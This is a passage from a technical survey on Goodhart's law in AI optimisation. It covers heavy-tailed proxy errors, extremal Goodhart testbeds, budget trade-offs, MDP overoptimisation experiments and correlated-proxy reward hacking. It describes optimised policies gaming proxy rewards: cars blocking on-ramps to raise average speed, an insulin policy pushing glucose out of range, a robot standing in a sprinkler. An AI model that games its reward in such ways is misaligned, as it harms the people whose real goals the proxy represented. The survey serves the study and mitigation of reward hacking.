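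None of this requires the goal and error to be independent. If the goal is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the original has almost the same average goal, so a heavy-tailed error allows an enormous reward with almost no improvement in the goal. If the goal and error are both light-tailed and independent, and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal grows without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty.

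The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to both grow in practice, which leaves room for real improvement. They also tested open reward models and found tails that looked light.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a rare event common much more heavily. In the example above, Rényi divergence of order 2 would be about 11.5 nats for the first policy and 18.4 for the second, so the penalty would rise as the policy pursues rarer rewards, whereas the KL penalty falls. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the average reward can rise. They also conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure, because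 its reward can grow only like a power of log n.

Both guarantees assume a tail that falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, up to scaling, which excludes power laws. More importantly, they bound the proxy rather than the goal. In best-of-n with heavy-tailed noise, the goal may fall back to its starting average even if the proxy grows slowly.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Most of the results about the goal assume that the error is independent of it, which is hard to believe of most real proxies. Robert Wadlow's weak legs, for example, were not independent of his height, because the same disorder caused both. A judge's mistakes about honest proposals may look like noise, but when a proposal is written to manipulate him, the manipulation that makes it bad also makes it score well.

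Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice, and they show that the assumption isn't easy to weaken. Suppose the goal is standard normal. The proxy is exact whenever the goal lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it has normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4. This proxy seems better than one with that noise everywhere, but an extreme proxy value is far more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from an excellent option with none. They say that the average goal value among options above a proxy threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It should tend to 1, because within the noisy range a higher goal value still makes an option more likely to pass the threshold. Their point still holds, since with the same noise everywhere the average would rise without limit.

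When the error depends on the goal, selection can also make the goal worse, not just stall progress. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. Selecting on the proxy then drives the average goal value towards minus infinity.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption and study two cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal with covariance c, and the goal has the larger variance. For a high threshold m, the average goal among options with M > m is approximately

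m × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2c).

When c = 0, this fraction is the shrinkage factor again. A positive covariance lowers the fraction, because error then makes up more of a high proxy value, but the goal still rises without limit. So dependence alone doesn't produce a Goodhart curve when the variables are jointly normal.

In the second case, the goal follows an exponential distribution, the error follows a power law, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is small. As selection tightens, the average goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. If the error's density falls like 1/x^b, the average goal eventually shrinks like 1/m^(b−1), so a lighter tail makes it fall faster. With independent errors, by contrast, Majka and El-Mhamdi associate a heavier tail with a worse outcome. A designer therefore can't predict how bad the failure will be from the heaviness of the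 error's tail alone.

These are two hand-picked cases, and the result doesn't establish which kind of dependence real proxies have. It does show that a random-function testbed should use independent noise as its baseline but not as its only setting.

One extra line of code can add dependence to the glitch testbed by restricting the glitch to options with a goal value below −1, while keeping the overall rate at one in a thousand. The correlation between proxy and goal hardly changes, at about 0.84. But with 10,000 options, the optimiser almost always picks a glitched one, so the average goal value of its picks is below −1, compared with 0 for random picks. This version does meet the standard in *Constructing Goodhart*.

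The two papers use the word "strong" differently, which can cause confusion:

| | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not used | Proxy and goal lose their correlation among the selected options, but the goal still goes to its maximum |
| Weak | More optimisation is useless | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | More optimisation is harmful | The goal goes to its minimum |

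The testbed with normal distributions is benign because the goal keeps rising with the proxy, even though their correlation fades towards zero among the top options, which all have similar proxy values. The earlier paper classifies a bounded goal with an independent power-law error as strong Goodhart. The later paper classifies it as only weak, because the goal falls back to its average but not below it.

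### Whether the heavy-tailed failure is regressional or extremal

The heavy-tailed failure can reasonably be called regressional, because the proxy is still the goal plus independent noise and the optimiser still loses by selecting for error. The same formula produces every option, however extreme, and someone who knew the noise distribution could calculate the whole curve in advance, including the point where it turns.

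But someone who didn't know the distribution and looked at a few hundred random options would see the goal rise with the proxy, and might reasonably draw a straight line through the points. If they then optimised harder, they would reach proxy values where the line is wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency and class it as extremal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton say that a falling goal in their language-model experiments must mean either noise that breaks their assumptions or a kind of Goodhart other than regressional, and they expect the cause to be mostly extremal.

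Manheim and Garrabrant's rule for an overlooked cause suggests classifying a testbed by whether the error behaves as the regulator assumed. A table of goals and proxies contains no assumption about the error. If a testbed draws heavy-tailed noise and nobody fits a model to the data, "regressional, with heavy-tailed noise" is the more accurate label. To claim an extremal failure, the designer should add a regulator who learns the relation between proxy and goal from ordinary options and then relies on it for extreme ones.

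## Building extremal Goodhart: a proxy fitted in one region and used in another

In a plain random-function testbed, each option is a row with a goal value and a proxy value. The options have no positions, so no row is closer to one row than to another. Someone who studies a hundred rows learns how the values are spread, but nothing in particular about the next row. Extremal Goodhart in the strict sense needs a fitting region, and options without positions don't form one. A regulator could sort the rows by proxy value and treat the ordinary scores as the fitting region, which is how heavy-tailed noise can look like extremal Goodhart. It is cleaner to give every option a position x and make both the goal and the proxy functions of x.

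### A straight line fitted to a curve

The goal is G(x) = x − 0.1x². The regulator observes it at many points spread evenly between 0 and 1 and fits the line M(x) = 0.9x + 0.017 by least squares. Between 0 and 1, the line is never off by more than 0.017 and its correlation with the goal is 0.9996, so the regulator has good reason to trust it.

Because the line slopes upwards, an optimiser that maximises it goes to the far end of whatever range it can search:

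| Range searched | Proxy reached | Goal reached | Average goal of a random x in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0 to 5 | 4.52 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| 0 to 10 | 9.02 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 0 to 20 | 18.02 | −20 | −3.33 |

The goal peaks at 2.5, where x = 5, and falls to −20 by x = 20. Once the range extends beyond 7.5, a random pick does better than the optimiser. Even without noise, this testbed therefore meets the strict standard in *Constructing Goodhart*, which requires a result worse than no optimisation.

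This testbed is a case of model insufficiency, which Manheim and Garrabrant write as M = G(s) + G′(s), where G′ is the error from simplifying. Here the error is 0.1x² − 0.1x + 0.017, which is tiny in the fitting region but about 38 at x = 20.

Between 1 and 5 the line already overstates the goal, but increasing the proxy still increases the goal. Fronsdal defines the extremal mechanism only by the directions in which the proxy and the goal rise fastest, which are the directions of their gradients. A stretch of optimisation counts as extremal if the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is negative, so that a small step up the proxy lowers the goal. With a single coordinate the cosine can only be 1 or −1, and in this testbed it changes sign at x = 5.

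That is a good test of when further optimisation does harm, but it doesn't identify the cause. Fronsdal trained a small neural network on ten points from a noisy linear model. Training error kept falling, while test error fell for the first ten passes through the data and then rose as the angle between the two gradients passed 90 degrees. Fronsdal calls this extremal. But a network that fits ten noisy points too closely is fitting their noise, which sounds more like the regressional variant. Heavy-tailed noise can also make a goal fall.

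A closer fit inside the region can make a proxy worse to optimize over a wider range. A comment on *Constructing Goodhart* suggests taking e^(−x²) as the goal and the first few terms of its Taylor series, which begins 1 − x² + x⁴/2, as the proxy. With two terms, the proxy peaks at x = 0, as the goal does. Adding the third term makes the proxy more accurate near zero, but also makes it grow without limit for large x, where the goal is almost zero, its worst possible value. At x = 3, the three-term proxy is 32.5 and the goal is about 0.0001.

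### A relation that changes at a boundary

The other subtype, change in regime, needs a boundary. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the goal equals the proxy M plus a constant, and the constant changes at the boundary. Suppose it changes from 0 to −15 at M = 10. A regulator who has only observed proxy values below 10 learns that the goal equals the proxy, which is true in that range. An optimiser that can reach M = 20 then gets a goal value of 5, whereas stopping at the boundary would have given 10.

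Taken literally, this is a rather weak testbed, because the goal rises with the proxy on both sides of the boundary. The goal drops only once, and an optimiser that could reach M = 25 would recover the whole loss. To make the failure get worse with pressure, a builder can also change the slope, for example by setting G = 20 − M above the boundary.

The boundary can lie in the measurement or in the world. Manheim and Garrabrant give examples of both. Wind gauges read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, and the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, however accurate the gauges are. Fronsdal suggests a proxy with a maximum, such as a camera that cannot register anything beyond a certain brightness. Past that point only small random fluctuations raise the proxy, so the optimiser goes back to selecting for noise.

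A plot of the goal against optimisation pressure can look the same for both subtypes. To tell them apart, the builder can collect more data inside the fitting region and fit a richer model to it. If that model predicts the goal outside the region, the original failure was model insufficiency. If it doesn't, the cause is less clear, because the richer model may still be too simple or the data too noisy. In the first testbed, a regulator who fits a quadratic to the same points recovers G exactly, and the new proxy sends the optimiser to x = 5. In the second, the regulator needs at least one observation from beyond the boundary, however many there are below it.

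Noise matters a lot for this check. Suppose each observation of G(x) = x − 0.1x² has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With observations between 0 and 1, it takes about 720 points for the estimated curvature to be expected to be two standard errors from zero. With observations between 0 and 2, it takes about 45, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the region's width.

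### Width, range and smoothness

A regulator who fits only straight lines can still go wrong with a wider fitting region. If the observations cover 0 to w, the fitted slope is 1 − 0.1w, which stays positive until w reaches 10. Even with observations up to 8, which show the goal peaking at 5 and then falling, the regulator would get an upward line and send the optimiser to 20. But anyone who plotted those data would notice the fall, so a narrow region makes a more believable testbed.

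The search range has to be long enough for the goal's curvature to make it fall. With G(x) = x − 0.01x², the fit on 0 to 1 is even better, but the peak moves out to x = 50, so a search up to 20 ends with a goal of 16 and no fall. The result also depends on the form of the proxy. If the proxy gave every x beyond 1 the value it had at 1, maximising it would give no reason to leave the fitting region.

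With best-of-n sampling, the result also depends on where the draws come from. If they all come from the fitting region, the optimiser never leaves it and can't produce an extremal failure. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 20, the average goal starts at −3.3 with a single draw and only gets worse, so there is no rise before the fall. A full Goodhart curve needs most draws to land in or near the fitting region and a few to land far outside. An exponential distribution with mean 1 does this, since it puts 63% of draws between 0 and 1. Using the same fitted line as before, the averages are:

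| Options searched | Average goal of the chosen option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | −2.69 |

A hand-written curve shows one failure chosen in advance, whereas smooth random functions let the failure vary from run to run. Garrabrant's forum question *how does gradient descent interact with goodhart* describes an experiment of the second kind. The experimenter generates a random goal function, for example from a neural network trained on random data, and then makes a proxy by adding a second random function to the goal or by training another network to copy it. The experimenter draws one group of points at random and produces another by starting at random points and moving uphill on the proxy, then compares the two groups' goal values at the same high proxy value.

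Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a collaborator tried this with small networks, training a proxy network on only 50 points from a goal network. They first trained the goal network on 1,023 random data points, because untrained networks were so smooth and alike that the proxy could learn them too easily. They then sampled a million points and took 50 gradient steps on the proxy from each. The optimised points had fairly consistently lower goal values than random points with nearly the same proxy value. When they trained the proxy to match the goal's gradient at the 50 points instead of its value, the optimised points had higher goal values than the random ones.

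As a check, they picked the best of 100 random points instead of taking gradient steps, and the difference disappeared. So local search can find options that are worse than random ones with the same proxy score, even without an intervention. Before using such a gap as evidence of causal Goodhart, a builder has to rule out the search method as its cause.

It is debatable whether this experiment shows extremal Goodhart. The 50 training points were spread over the whole space the random points came from, so the proxy had gaps between its data points but no clear region outside them. A strict version would draw the training points from one corner of the space and let the optimiser search all of it. John Maxwell, in an answer to Garrabrant, expects a learned proxy's errors to be larger away from its training data, so the highest-scoring points may be far from that data and score highly mostly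 because of error.

Local search may also never get there. Another answer compares it to water running downhill in the United States, which is much more likely to end up at the mouth of the Mississippi than in Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower. A testbed can contain a disastrous region that a gradient method almost never reaches and random sampling finds fairly often, or the reverse, so both are worth running.

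### Attributes that share a budget

A proxy can also be accurate about everything it includes and fail because of what it leaves out, like a factory's nail count in *Constructing Goodhart*. A state is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve one quality without making another worse. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that most real systems probably start near such a state, because nobody opposes an improvement with no downside. Even then, raising the nail count may make the output more valuable at first, if the factory was making too few nails.

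The discussion below the essay includes a version with two variables. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and the feasible points satisfy x² + y² < 1. Suppose a run starts at (0, 0.8) and raises x. Until x reaches about 0.6, y can stay at 0.8, so the goal rises from 0.8 to about 1.4. After that, y must fall to keep the point inside the disc. The goal peaks at about 1.41, where x and y are equal, then falls towards 1 as y approaches 0.

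The failure depends on starting with a good amount of whatever the proxy omits. A run that starts at (0, 0) shows no fall, because the goal rises straight to 1. Selecting from points drawn evenly across the disc shows no fall either, because the average y is zero at every x.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a general model of this kind. A state of the world has L attributes. A human's utility U is continuous, and both U and a cost function C increase with every attribute. A state is feasible if C is at most zero and no attribute is below its lower bound. The human gives a robot a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others, and the robot moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

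Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, utility, the sum of the four, is 16. Trading diversity and well-being evenly for revenue and engagement raises utility to 20, when all four equal 5, and then lowers it to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found an eventual loss of utility whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

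They prove that if the robot's path settles to a single state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

That isn't always bad overall, and a second theorem gives a condition under which it is. The condition is that, for every u, the set of states with C ≤ 0 and utility at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the constraint or has low utility. Then, for any chosen level, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility to that level or below, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. The converse also holds. The condition is typically met because each attribute has diminishing returns or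 rising costs.

The recommender example doesn't quite fit these assumptions. The square of an attribute rises again as the attribute falls below zero, so the cost rises with every attribute only if none of them can go negative. But if attributes can't go below zero, utility can't fall arbitrarily low.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects more generally that the theorem describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low, but they may not be. His example has two features, with x + y as the goal, x as the proxy, and a budget of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The first two rows below are his, and the third reduces the lower bound. The highest feasible value of the goal is 6.64, reached when x and y are equal.

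| Start | Lowest possible y | Goal at the start | Goal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 6 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | −10 | 4 | −5.68 |

The compactness condition holds in every row, but in the second row maximising the proxy leaves things slightly better than they were.

The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. For example, Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the ranking of states or where the optimiser ends up, but the condition no longer holds.

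He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that every feasible state with the highest true utility has some omitted feature above its floor, which implies that maximising the proxy will miss the best outcome. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. This implies that the run ends with lower true utility than it started with.

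Assuming Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion, because the first theorem already puts the run in a state where that feature is at its floor. The condition is still useful to a builder, who can check it before running anything. It holds from (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 has a goal above 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2). Neither condition shows how soon the fall comes, and Neth acknowledges that all these results concern the long run.

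Omitting any term from the reward function in a sequential problem also makes it possible, under certain conditions, to raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* credits this result to Skalse and colleagues (2022).

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest a remedy that can also serve as a control experiment, which is to have the robot hold the omitted attributes constant. Then any gain in a proxy that scores the remaining attributes as the human would is also a gain in utility. Neth doubts that anyone can do this in practice, because people use proxies precisely when they can't measure everything, but the builder of a testbed can do it. If the failure disappears when the robot holds the omitted attributes constant, competition for the budget caused it.

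Fronsdal lists limited-resource problems among the examples of extremal Goodhart. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, that requires a region where somebody learned to trust the proxy, which both Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and Neth's lack. The inside of the disc is the natural candidate, and a commenter under *Constructing Goodhart* says that without it there would be no reason to think x was a good proxy. If the regulator learned the relation there, where the budget still has slack, then the edge is a boundary and the failure is a change in regime. Without such a region, the failure doesn't need an extreme proxy value. A run that starts on the edge with x and y equal loses from its first step, when x is only 0.71. A builder who wants to call a budget testbed extremal should fit the proxy where the budget has slack and start the run there.

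A proxy can also include every attribute but give them the wrong weights. In a simple market model, an agent shops for a household that values several goods. If the agent spends a share f_j of the budget on good j, the household's utility is the sum of c_j × log f_j, where c_j is the household's weight for that good. Utility is highest when spending is proportional to these weights. An agent with the wrong weights spends in proportion to those instead, and the household loses C × KL(true shares‖mistaken shares) in utility, where C is the sum of the true weights and KL is the divergence already used to measure optimisation pressure. If two goods each have a true weight of 1, the household loses 1.02 with an agent using weights of 9 to 1, and 3.23 with one using 99 to 1. The loss grows without limit as the agent's weight for one good approaches zero.

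Whether harder optimisation hurts on average depends on how wrong the weights are. Researchers simulated many random households and ranked 1,000 random budgets by the agent's estimate. When the weights were typically off by a factor of about 2.7, average true utility rose all the way to the top-ranked budget. When they were off by a factor of about 20, it rose across the lowest-ranked 950 or so budgets and then dropped sharply.

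The mistaken weights apply to every budget, ordinary or extreme, so this model has no fitting region either, and random errors in the weights act much like noise in a proxy. A forgotten good, however, can produce extremal Goodhart in the strict sense. If every household the regulator observed spent nearly the same share on salt, he could leave salt out and still predict their satisfaction well. The optimiser then cuts salt to zero, which none of those households did. This is model insufficiency, because the same formula holds throughout and enough data on the small differences in salt would have shown that it mattered.

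## Gridworlds and random decision processes with two reward functions

In a Markov decision process, an optimiser chooses among policies, and the same two reward functions score every policy. A designer therefore can't draw a separate error for each option, as in a random-function testbed. The error is in the proxy reward function, and how much of it affects a policy depends on the states the policy visits. Karwowski and colleagues studied this kind of testbed on a large scale in a 2024 ICLR paper.

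### The worlds and the measure

They used four kinds of world:

| World | How it works | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | The agent moves in four directions or waits, and the upper-left and lower-right corners end the episode | 2×2 to 14×14 |
| Cliff | A gridworld with a cliff along the bottom row, where any move next to the cliff has a 50% chance of a fall | 2×2 to 9×9 |
| Random MDP | Random transition probabilities and two terminal states | 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions |
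| Tree MDP | Each action leads down one branch, and half the leaves end the episode while the rest lead back to the root | Depth 2 to 9 |

Each world has two random reward functions, R0 and R1, drawn from the same distribution, with a random share of the values set to zero. R0 is the true reward, and the ten proxies are mixtures of the two, R_t = (1 − t)R0 + tR1, with t between 0 and 1, so a larger t gives a worse proxy. Even R1 is probably not completely unrelated to R0, because both functions favour reaching a terminal state in most of the worlds. In those worlds, terminal states have rewards between 0 and 1, and all other states have rewards between −1 and 0.

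Karwowski and colleagues measured the distance between two reward functions as an angle, after removing differences that can't affect how policies rank. When the angle is zero, the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

They set optimisation pressure in two ways. One was the bonus for randomness described earlier. The other was to choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the proxy return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. A smaller α means more pressure.

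Their main measure, the normalised drop height, is the fall in true return from its peak to full pressure, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. (The 2023 preprint by Karwowski and colleagues defines it with the opposite sign, so its drops are negative.)

The drop was above zero in 19.3% of 30,400 data points, which shows that two fixed reward functions on a small board can produce a Goodhart curve. Each world contributes 20 data points, from ten proxies and two ways of setting the pressure, so there are only about 1,500 separate worlds. The percentage also depends on the chosen mix of worlds and proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

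It also counts every drop, however small, and most seem to have been small. In a follow-up on random MDPs, the fitted average drop rose from about 0.003 for agents that ignore the future to about 0.010 for those that value it almost as much as the present. These averages include runs with no drop.

Other follow-ups suggest what a testbed builder should vary. The angle between the rewards mattered most. Its correlation with drop height was 0.29, and closer proxies tended to peak later. Karwowski and colleagues call the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but the correlation was only −0.06. The number of states made no detectable difference, so small worlds are probably enough for this purpose.

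### Why the true return turns down

The explanation starts from a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

For any reward function R, a policy's expected return is the sum of η(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in η.

The achievable occupancy measures form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon without dents. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Policies that randomise produce the points between the corners. With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

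If training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest, it can at first follow the proxy reward directly. The true return rises too if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Eventually the path meets a face of the polytope and has to turn to slide along it, and the new direction may lower the true return. The same can happen at each further face.

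A made-up two-dimensional polytope shows the whole sequence. It is the triangle where x and y are at least 0 and 0.8x + 0.6y is at most 1. The true reward is (1, 0), so the true return is x. The proxy reward is (0.5, 0.866), at 60 degrees to the true reward. Training starts at (0.2, 0.2).

| Stage | x | y | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| Path meets the slanted edge | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 1.06 |
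| End | 0 | 1.67 | 0 | 1.44 |

The proxy return rises throughout, while the true return almost triples and then falls to zero. The best achievable true return is 1.25, at the corner (1.25, 0), so the normalised drop height is 0.59/1.25, or 0.47.

The outcome can change abruptly with the angle. The direction perpendicular to the slanted edge is 36.9 degrees from the true reward. Optimizing a proxy at 36 degrees leads down the edge to (1.25, 0), the corner with the highest true return, while optimizing one at 38 degrees leads up the edge to (0, 1.67), where the true return is zero. Karwowski and colleagues found the same kind of jump in an MDP with two states and two actions, where a policy trained on a more distant proxy ended at a different corner.

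Whether the true return rises first depends on the path training takes as well as on the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly the steepest path, but this is not a theorem. Suppose the proxy and the triangle are the same as before, and the triangle's corners are three actions in a one-step problem. With the bonus for randomness, training then starts from an equal mixture of the three actions, where the true return is 0.42, and the true return falls from the outset.

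### Stopping at the edge

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the next gain in proxy return per unit of distance would be less than sin θ times the length of the proxy reward vector. Beyond that point, return would start to fall under some reward function within θ of the proxy, and that function could be the true one.

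In the triangle, the proxy vector has length 1 and sin 60° is 0.87, so the rule stops training when the proxy return rises by less than 0.87 per unit of distance. It rises by 1 on the first stretch but only 0.39 along the edge, so training stops on reaching the edge, where the true return peaks. With a proxy at 30 degrees, training also stops there, at a true return of 0.83, but continuing would have raised the true return to 1.25.

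In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but its caution lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of world. The loss was smallest in random MDPs, about 30% in ordinary gridworlds, and largest in cliff worlds. The rule also needs a limit on θ, which is easy to calculate in a testbed but hard to know elsewhere.

### Regressional or extremal

Karwowski and colleagues cite Manheim and Garrabrant but don't say which of the four variants their environments reproduce. Because both reward functions are fixed, the candidates are regressional and extremal Goodhart.

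The proxy's construction looks regressional. Apart from its scale, each proxy is the true reward plus a random error, and the same formula applies to every policy. In the triangle, x is the goal and y is the error. Full optimisation ends at the corner with the most error.

The shape of the curve looks extremal because optimizing the proxy raises the goal until the path meets a boundary, then lowers it. In the simple regressional model, where goal and noise are both normal, the expected goal never falls.

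An extremal failure also needs a fitting region, and the experiments have none. Karwowski and colleagues informally describe a proxy as correlated with the goal over some distribution of policies, but they don't specify a distribution for their worlds. The correlation between true and proxy return can depend heavily on this choice. It is about −0.08 for points sampled evenly from the whole triangle, which gives no reason to trust the proxy, and 0.5 in a small circle around the starting point.

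A regulator who fitted a line inside that circle would predict a true return of 0.2 + 0.5 × (proxy return − 0.27). This prediction is exact along the path up to the edge. At the end of the path, it is 0.79, but the true return is 0.

The experiments in their current form are better labelled "regressional, with a turn at a boundary". To make one an extremal testbed, a researcher could sample policies close to the starting policy, fit the relation between the two returns there, and then optimise. The failure would then come from a change in regime, because x and y begin to trade off only at the boundary, much as they do when attributes share a budget.

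### Almost every proxy is hackable

The polytope also helps explain an earlier and more general result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return on one and lowers the return on the other, and unhackable otherwise. They prove that over all policies, including randomised ones, a pair is unhackable only if one reward function gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically.

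The proof is short for policies that can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose the two rewards in an unhackable pair share a best policy and a worst policy. Choosing between these two policies with a biased coin can achieve any expected return in between. Suppose another policy has the same return as a coin with a 40% chance of the best policy under the first reward, but a 60% chance under the second. A fair coin then has a higher return than that policy under the first reward and a lower return under the second, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this, every policy must match the same coin under both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

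Restricting attention to a finite set of policies can avoid the problem, but restricting it to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, the proxy and the true reward never rank two fixed cleaning plans in opposite orders. If it counts only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward.

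Even the first of these proxies becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the goal. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Finding that a proxy is hackable is therefore only weak evidence that training on it in a testbed will lower the true return. In the triangle, the proxy at 30 degrees is hackable because moving from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.4) raises it from 0.27 to 0.29 while halving the true return, yet training on it ends at the best corner. Most of the pairs that Karwowski and colleagues drew must be hackable too, but four in five data points show no drop. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

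### A baseline policy that makes the proxy believable

Neither of these approaches explains why anyone would have trusted the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, fill this gap with a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. Their definition has two parts:

- A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
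- Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The first part rules out rewards that never resembled the goal. The second is close to the standard in *Constructing Goodhart*, but its baseline is sensible behaviour instead of a random choice. It can give a different result from normalised drop height. If training in the triangle starts at (0, 0) and that point is the baseline, the true return rises to 0.54 and then falls back to 0. The normalised drop height is 0.43, but this isn't reward hacking, because the final policy is no worse than the baseline.

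Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. The table gives the true reward of the base policy, of a policy optimised for the proxy alone, and of the best policy optimised with a penalty for moving away from the base.

| Environment | How the proxy differs from the goal | Base policy | Proxy alone | Best with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Average speed replaces commuting time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
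| Pandemic control | Omits the political cost of restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | A small reward model replaces a large one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato gridworld | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five, the proxy correlated with the goal under the base policy, and optimising the proxy alone did worse on the goal than the base policy. In the traffic case, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The optimised cars block the on-ramps, which raises the average speed by keeping the highway clear but leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

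Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so this behaviour lies outside the region where speed was informative. Laidlaw and colleagues also report, more generally, that optimised policies find high proxy and low true rewards in situations the base policy was very unlikely to reach. This matches extremal Goodhart much better than anything in the random worlds does, because the base policy supplies the fitting region. The tomato world is harder to classify because the sprinkler changes what the robot sees, which could count as tampering.

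However, the definition accepts any positive correlation, so a proxy with r = 0.05 qualifies. Such a weak proxy contains a lot of error even under the base policy, so part of any loss may be regressional. A builder who wants to isolate extremal Goodhart should aim for a high r and report it.

The base policy also changes how to measure the distance that a policy has moved. Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, here scaled so that each adds up to 1:

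χ² = Σ (η_new − η_base)² / η_base.

Because of the division by η_base, moving into rarely visited states counts as a long way. They prove that for any policy that stays within the situations the base policy visits,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r,

where each gain is relative to the base policy and in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy.

This guarantee is closely related to the early-stopping rule. The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², so the guarantee requires the policy to achieve more than √(1 − r²) of the largest gain possible at that distance. That fraction is 60% for r = 0.8 and 98% for r = 0.2. If the correlation r is the cosine of an angle θ, then √(1 − r²) is sin θ, the threshold Karwowski and colleagues use. The main difference is that their distance treats all states alike, while this one depends on what the base policy normally does.

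Penalising differences in individual actions, as developers usually do with language models, can miss such moves. In the glucose environment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy improved on the base policy there, but a penalty on actions did not.

The penalised runs also serve as controls. If the failure disappears when the penalty keeps the policy near familiar situations, leaving those situations probably caused the failure. This isn't conclusive, because the penalty also weakens optimisation in general, which would reduce a regressional failure too.

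Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same five environments but don't rely on a single true reward. They train the policy to do well under the worst reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. With the rewards scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, the worst-case gain is

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

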